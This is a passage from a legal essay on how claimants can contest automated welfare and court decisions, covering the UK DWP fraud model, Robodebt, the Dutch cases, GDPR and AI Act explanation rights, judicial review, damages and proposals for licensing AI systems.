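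The department's own fairness analysis of February 2024, which it released after a freedom of information request, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected. These disparities are a warning sign, but they aren't evidence of a scandal like the Dutch childcare benefits one, because a person reviews each case the model refers and nobody has shown that the model led to false accusations on that scale.

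Outsiders would also struggle to show it. When the campaign group Privacy International asked which indicators the DWP's fraud systems used, the department refused to say, arguing that disclosure would help criminals. Wieringa (2021), in *Disability and AI*, noted that the Dutch state had defended SyRI in the same way. The Public Law Project told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the DWP "has rarely been proactive" in publishing information about its use of machine learning, Civil Service World reported in April 2026. The government now has a public register of algorithmic tools, but Chichet points out that people can know a tool exists without knowing what it brings to an official's attention and what it leaves out.

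The department's argument has some force. If it announced that requests from new bank accounts at certain addresses scored high, organised fraudsters would use other accounts and addresses. That is a good reason to keep the weights and the threshold confidential, but not to withhold factors such as age or nationality, which people cannot change to lower their scores. After refusing someone an advance, the DWP could also tell them which facts it doubts without revealing how it identified those facts.

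*Struggling to combat the code* (Sinclair, 2025) doubts that existing British law will force it to. The UK kept the GDPR's rules on automated decisions after Brexit, but Sinclair knows of no British judgment in which a claimant relied on them successfully. Some of these rules cover only decisions made without human involvement, and a claimant can hardly disprove a department's assurance that an official meaningfully reviewed the case. Freedom of information law has not helped much either. The Public Law Project went to two tribunals to learn how a Home Office tool selects couples for sham marriage investigations, and lost in both. The Information Commissioner, who enforces both sets of rules, issued only two GDPR fines in 2024–25.

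Sinclair leaves open whether the British failures are specific to automation or reflect public bodies' long-standing tendency to break administrative law. Robodebt and the Dutch repayments look more like the latter. The Advances Model is harder to classify, because even an official who wants to give reasons may be unable to reconstruct why a machine learning model scored a request highly.

### What an authority now has to explain

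Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her as a poor risk.

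The Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. Showing how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For Elena, this might be "your score would have been 52 if your declared income had matched your employer's records". If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

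This is more practical than publishing source code, which Fink and Gentile raised as a possibility. National law may not require authorities to disclose source code anyway. In *A Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm*, Zußner (2026) considers a hypothetical case and concludes that an Austrian claimant has no right to the code, because it need not form part of the reasons for the decision. Zußner also concludes that the claimant can still ask the administrative court to review the decision for discrimination.

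The right leaves a large gap in welfare because it is certain to apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. *The use of algorithmic systems by public administrations* notes that most public bodies still use algorithms mainly to inform officials. The Court narrowed the gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 by holding that a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. If Elena's official suspends every file that scores above 80, the office probably can't avoid the right by arguing that the official made the decision. But the GDPR also lets member states restrict access rights to protect interests such as social security. British courts may take these judgments into account but no longer have to follow them.

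Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of the decisions that Article 15 misses, because it also applies when a human decides. If an authority relied on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, anyone significantly affected by the decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It may not include a model that only selects files for investigation. Article 86 probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt either, since the Act does not treat software that only carries out rules written by people as AI.

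Under the Act's timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in another chapter, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. With that delay, claimants' right to an explanation would take effect before any benefits system legally counted as high-risk.

### Galetta and Hofmann's case for automation

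Galetta and Hofmann would still allow automation in public administration. They argue that fixed-rule software can treat a mass of claims more consistently than many separate officials, and that constitutional law might sometimes even require an administration to use automated systems. They note that software already decides more than 70% of applications to Norway's state student loan fund. They would require detailed reasons for each decision as well as the detailed legal basis. These reasons, especially about the information and data behind the decision, would let a human review it and help the authority monitor its system over time.

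They warn that human involvement can be a trompe-l'oeil, an optical illusion, in which an official signs a decision that the software has in effect already made. They also reject the idea that full automation removes discretion, because programmers have to interpret the law when they write the software. In Robodebt, for example, somebody decided that average earnings could stand in for a person's actual earnings in a fortnight.

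Galetta and Hofmann agree with Gentile almost entirely about giving reasons. Fink and Gentile's border officer would also fail Galetta and Hofmann's test, and both pairs treat reasons as necessary for later review.

Galetta and Hofmann's conditions would probably have stopped Robodebt, because the government would have had to ask Parliament for a power to average incomes and then tell each person that it had averaged theirs. SyRI had a statute with a long list of permitted data, but it did not disclose how the model used them. Dutch statutes still do not define an automated administrative decision, according to Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) in *Netherlands*. The childcare scandal is the hardest case for both pairs of authors, because the highest administrative court accepted the legal basis for the all-or-nothing repayments for years, and an official could have stated the reason for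 them clearly.

The focus on data suggests a workable compromise for the DWP. The department could tell a claimant which records it relied on and which of them it doubts, while still keeping the model's weights from fraudsters. She could then supply a missing payslip, but she couldn't find out whether the model had picked her because of her nationality.

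## Judicial review, remedies and proposed safeguards

A claimant will probably have to go to court if the authority rejects her payslip or if she suspects that her nationality counted against her. Elena, whose housing benefit stopped after her file scored 87, would have difficulty at every stage.

### Contesting an automated decision

Elena's letter did not mention a score, and the GDPR's duty to tell people about automated decisions clearly applies only when no official is involved. Under the AI Act, an authority that uses a listed high-risk system must tell people even if the system only assists an official. But the Commission proposed to postpone this duty along with other high-risk rules. Without that notice, Elena's lawyer may win by arguing only about the payslip, and the authority will keep using the model to score other people.

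French law is stricter, at least about fully automated decisions. In 2018 the Constitutional Council allowed public bodies to make such decisions, but only because the statute included guarantees, which Gentile describes in her handbook chapter on AI and judicial power. The authority must disclose in the decision itself that it used an algorithm, a court must be able to review the decision, and the authority must understand the software well enough to explain in detail how it processed the person's data.

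If Elena does learn about the score, the office or its supplier still holds the evidence she needs. Eric Loomis had this problem in Wisconsin. He had pleaded guilty to eluding a police officer, and the judge who sentenced him saw a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from a questionnaire. The developer would not disclose how it weighed the answers. Loomis argued that he was denied due process because of this secrecy and because the tool tended to score men higher than women.

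The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's challenge in 2016. It accepted that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and it required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits. But it saw no problem with the tool's use of gender, and held that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score.

Gentile thinks the court understated how far a score can shape a sentence. The warnings are a weak safeguard for the same reason. A judge who reads them learns that scores are sometimes wrong, but can't tell whether the score in the current case is.

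Gentile prefers the approach of Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, in a 2019 case about software that assigned newly recruited teachers to schools. Some high-scoring teachers got posts far from home while colleagues with lower scores got posts nearby. The judges praised the speed of digital administration but insisted that an algorithm must be comprehensible and open to full judicial scrutiny. They found the assignments unlawful because nobody could justify the illogical result.

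Unlike Elena, the teachers could compare their scores and postings with those of their colleagues and see that something had gone wrong. A single score of 87 doesn't look illogical, so Elena would need other claimants' scores, or access to the model, to give a judge anything to scrutinise.

Article 47 of the Charter should help a person challenging an automated decision, if the case falls within EU law. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening airline passengers' data, the Court of Justice of the EU warned that opaque AI might deprive people of an effective remedy, because nobody could work out why the program had flagged them. Gentile takes this to mean that the opacity of automated decisions may in itself breach Article 47. Her reading is a little broad, since the Court was discussing self-learning systems in one screening scheme, but the reasoning is hard to limit to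 passenger screening. The Court also held that judges, and normally the passenger too, must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work.

If Elena wins, the court annuls the suspension and the office has to decide again, but it doesn't have to reopen the other files that the model flagged. Gentile accepts this limit. She writes that judgments settle individual cases, while legislation protects people more effectively because it applies to everyone. She wants judges to use the rules they have in the meantime, which lasted about four years under Robodebt.

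### Courts that use AI themselves

In *Loomis*, a court rather than a benefits office relied on the software. Most of Gentile's chapter is about courts' use of AI, particularly whether it could relieve two crises that she sees in courts around the world. The first is inefficiency, with growing backlogs, longer cases and rising fees. The second is what she calls "contestation", or attacks on judges' authority, such as the British newspaper headline that called three High Court judges "enemies of the people" over a Brexit ruling.

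AI is more likely to help with the first problem. Gentile cites reports that China's "smart courts", which handle small civil claims, have cleared part of their backlog. But she doubts that the public gets good value from digital courts. She argues that the British government cut legal aid to pay for digitisation, and that the promised benefits are late. The cuts matter because Article 47 guarantees legal aid to people who need it to reach a court. However, her evidence shows only that the cuts and the spending happened in the same period. The main cuts took effect in 2013, three years before the court reform programme began, so they probably had other causes.

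Her other argument about efficiency is stronger. Many people would accept AI for a court's administrative work but not for judging, and Gentile thinks the two are nearly impossible to separate. Her example is a virtual hearing, which seems logistical but may change how a judge perceives the parties. She supports this with rather indirect evidence from studies of remote teaching and video meetings.

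Legal Futures reports that Dame Victoria Sharp, until recently one of England's most senior judges, asked what criteria AI would apply if courts used it to rank cases by urgency, pick out "low complexity" claims or recommend deciding them on paper. Each of these uses would affect how much attention a judge gives a case, even though none involves writing a judgment.

Gentile concedes that software might make rulings more predictable and so reduce criticism that judges are arbitrary, but she thinks the drawbacks outweigh this benefit. Standardised rulings would neglect the circumstances of each case, and governments would find predictable courts easier to control. People would still want to challenge the results, and would be angrier if nobody could explain them. She compares this with video refereeing in football, which was meant to end arguments over decisions but led to arguments about the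 video referee.

The chapter overstates one point when it calls the opacity of automated systems "clear and uncontroversial". That is fair for complex models, but anyone can check a program that calculates a court fee from a published table. Gentile also limits the claim to the technology of the time, early 2024.

Her worry about government control goes back to her 2022 essay on judicial independence. *Why a Human Court?* quotes her argument that government influence over a court's data centres, training data or algorithm design "would be liable to raise doubts about the court's independence".

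This argument seems to matter most in judicial review of the administration, where the government is the defendant, though Gentile does not apply it there. In England, the agency that runs the courts and buys their software belongs to the Ministry of Justice. Suppose the agency introduced a tool, trained on past cases, that classified benefit disputes as simple and sent them for a quick decision on paper. Elena's case would be over before anyone asked about the model that scored her, without any minister having to put pressure on a judge.

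Such a tool would not be sinister in itself, since governments have always paid for courts and clerks have always sorted cases. A lot depends on whether judges know its criteria and can overrule it. Sharp worried that judges would gradually stop overruling it. According to Rozenberg, in *Intelligence v Independence*, Sharp described a drift from standard summaries to standard risk scores and eventually to standard outcomes, in a court system that still looked independent.

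Council of Europe guidelines on generative AI would guarantee access to a human judge and prevent an AI system's output from binding a court. They would also keep judicial data and infrastructure under the exclusive control of the public authority that provides the courts' IT. This addresses Gentile's concern about foreign companies holding judicial data. It offers less protection against governments, since in many countries that authority is a ministry or answers to one.

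### Human intervention

Article 22 of the GDPR is the safeguard people usually mention first. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An authority can seemingly avoid it by having an official sign the decision.

The Court of Justice closed part of this loophole when it held in *SCHUFA* that a score can itself be a decision. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The Court saw that this argument would leave her with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency would not count as having made a decision.

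Elena could use the same argument, but she would have to prove that the official drew strongly on her score of 87. The best evidence would be statistical. If officials suspend benefits in 98 of every 100 files that score above 80, their review probably adds little. Only the office has those figures, so she would again struggle to get the evidence she needs.

Even if she proves it, Article 22 lets a member state authorise fully automated decisions by statute. The Court has said that such a statute must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the result. These safeguards are useful, but an official who merely confirms the score would formally satisfy the requirement for human intervention, an illusion that Galetta and Hofmann warn about.

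The UK loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 with provisions that generally permit fully automated decisions and tightly restrict only those that use sensitive data, such as health information. People still have the right to be told about a significant automated decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act defines a fully automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". This is an improvement in principle, but ministers can make regulations about which cases meet this definition.

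The main change for a claimant is that the authority can now usually automate her decision first and let her object afterwards, whereas under the old rule it needed a specific justification before automating. A tenant whose rent is due within days may not have time to object.

### Regulators and impact assessments

Elena could also complain to the data protection authority for free. The *SCHUFA* case began with such a complaint. The regulator rejected it, and the woman took the regulator to court. In a companion ruling issued the same day as *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice held that national judges must fully review such rejections.

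Gentile and Lynskey (2022), in *Deficient by Design?*, examined how regulators handle data protection complaints that cross borders within the EU. The authority of the country where a company has its main establishment leads the case and must seek agreement with the other authorities concerned. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, makes a binding decision. Gentile and Lynskey think this procedure is at fault for slow enforcement, which critics usually blame on particular regulators, above all the Irish one. They argue that the procedure's key terms are unclear, the lead authority has too much power, complainants have weak procedural rights, and enforcement differs from country to country.

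Their best example is a case against Twitter. The Irish authority investigated only whether Twitter had reported a data breach properly. Other authorities suspected further violations, but the Board couldn't establish them because the Irish investigation had not collected the evidence. The German authority proposed a fine of between €7.3 million and €22 million, but Ireland imposed €450,000. In a later case against WhatsApp, the Board was firmer and the fine rose fourfold, so the procedure can correct a lenient regulator, at least on the size of the fine.

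Very little of this would affect Elena, because the cross-border procedure generally does not cover public authorities. The GDPR leaves processing by public authorities, and by private bodies carrying out a public task, to the regulator of their own country. The critique is relevant mainly when a supplier uses people's data for its own purposes, as Google might with pupils' data. Brito Bastos and Pałka (2023), in *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?*, propose centralised enforcement for cases of common European concern, which would not cover a local benefits office either.

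The lesson about scope still applies, however, because a regulator's choice of what to investigate largely determines what anyone will find. If Elena's regulator examines only whether the office answered her request for data on time, nobody will look at the model. In a domestic case, there are no other regulators to object to that limit.

Article 85 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, adds another complaint procedure. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems on the market. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle complainants to a decision on their case.

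Article 27 could be more useful because it applies before anyone has suffered harm. Before using most kinds of listed high-risk system, a public body must assess the impact on fundamental rights. It must describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong, and then notify the supervisory authority of the results. Before scoring any tenants, Elena's office would have to ask whether the model might single out foreigners. But the proposed delay to December 2027 covers Article 27 too. The office would also be assessing its own plan, much as South Wales Police did when it wrongly concluded that its cameras did not interfere with anyone's private life.

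### Damages and bans

Gentile spoke at a conference in Madrid in July 2024 about the possibilities for damages when public administrations use AI, according to Leiden University's *Europa Institute at the ICON-S 2024 Conference* (2024). In her essay with Fink the year before, she had been pessimistic about claims against EU bodies.

The GDPR offers national claimants an easier route in some cases. If an authority broke data protection law, for example by relying on inaccurate records, the person affected can claim for financial loss or distress without showing that the breach was serious. The authority escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. In a 2023 case against Bulgaria's tax agency, from which hackers had stolen personal data, the Court of Justice held that even a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

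Elena would still have to prove the breach and her loss. Gentile warns that courts which treat software as just a tool may demand more evidence than a victim can obtain. She pointed to a proposed EU directive on AI liability that addressed this problem, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Even with enough evidence, few lawyers would take Elena's case if the unlawful suspension cost her €300 in late fees. If an authority owes €300 each to 10,000 people, most of them may never claim it.

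Gentile has also suggested banning some uses of AI. A ban spares people from having to prove what a system did to them. The AI Act already prohibits a few practices, including some forms of social scoring and predicting solely from profiling that someone will commit a crime. The Court of Justice in effect imposed another ban in *Ligue des droits humains*, when it ruled out self-learning systems that change their criteria for screening passengers without human review.

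Bans are hard to word. A ban on "social scoring" would probably not cover a fraud model that uses only housing and income data, while a ban on all risk scores in welfare would also stop systems that find people who are missing out on benefits. Authorities can also work around a narrow ban, as Dutch ministries did when they kept profiling neighbourhoods after the SyRI judgment. Bans seem most useful where a technique can't meet a legal requirement however well an authority runs it. A model that stops someone's benefit without human involvement, and whose decisions can't be explained, is a good candidate.

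### Licensing and automatic redress

Sanchez-Graells thinks that most of these remedies offer "too little, too late", because one badly configured system can wrong thousands of people before any of them can sue. The error can also spread to other agencies, for instance if the tax authority opens an investigation because the benefits office flagged someone for fraud.

He proposes that an independent authority should license AI systems before public bodies use them. He rejects self-assessment by the public body or its supplier, which is what Article 27 in effect requires. People would also have a right not to be affected by decisions from a system that is unlicensed or violates the terms of its licence. Elena could then win by showing that the office had no licence, without explaining what was wrong with her score.

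Some errors would get through, so he adds a duty of automatic redress. Once an authority has notice of a potential harm, it would have to suspend the system, provide redress to everyone affected without waiting for claims, and report to the licensing body. Other authorities with the same system would have to help repair it.

This would protect far more people than anything Gentile proposes for the courtroom, including those who never learn that a model scored them. It would require a new regulator with enough experts to examine benefits, policing and border systems, and enough staff to re-examine them whenever someone changes a model. With too few, it would either delay useful systems or approve bad ones. Its remit would also matter a great deal, since a body that licensed only AI would have had no authority over Robodebt, for instance.

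The duty to suspend a system also needs a higher threshold than "potential" harm. Almost any complaint alleges potential harm, and if one complaint could halt the software that pays housing benefit, other tenants would miss rent payments. Suspending only the harmful function, such as the fraud score, would be safer because payments could continue.

Gentile's approach is easier to introduce, because the duty to give reasons and judicial review already exist in law and judges can strengthen them case by case. But it places much of the burden on claimants and protects mainly those with the knowledge, time and money to sue. Sanchez-Graells would shift that burden to the state. He doubts that judges could fully achieve this by interpreting Articles 41 and 47, so his plan probably needs legislation.

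Automatic redress looks like the easier half to enact. A national parliament could impose it on its own benefits authority without a new regulator, as long as the authority recorded which decisions each version of its software had influenced. The Robodebt refunds show that large-scale correction is possible, though they took years of litigation.

Neither half would replace an individual remedy. A well-designed, properly licensed model could still give Elena an 87 because a former tenant is registered at her flat. No audit of the system would find that mistake, and only she could point it out.
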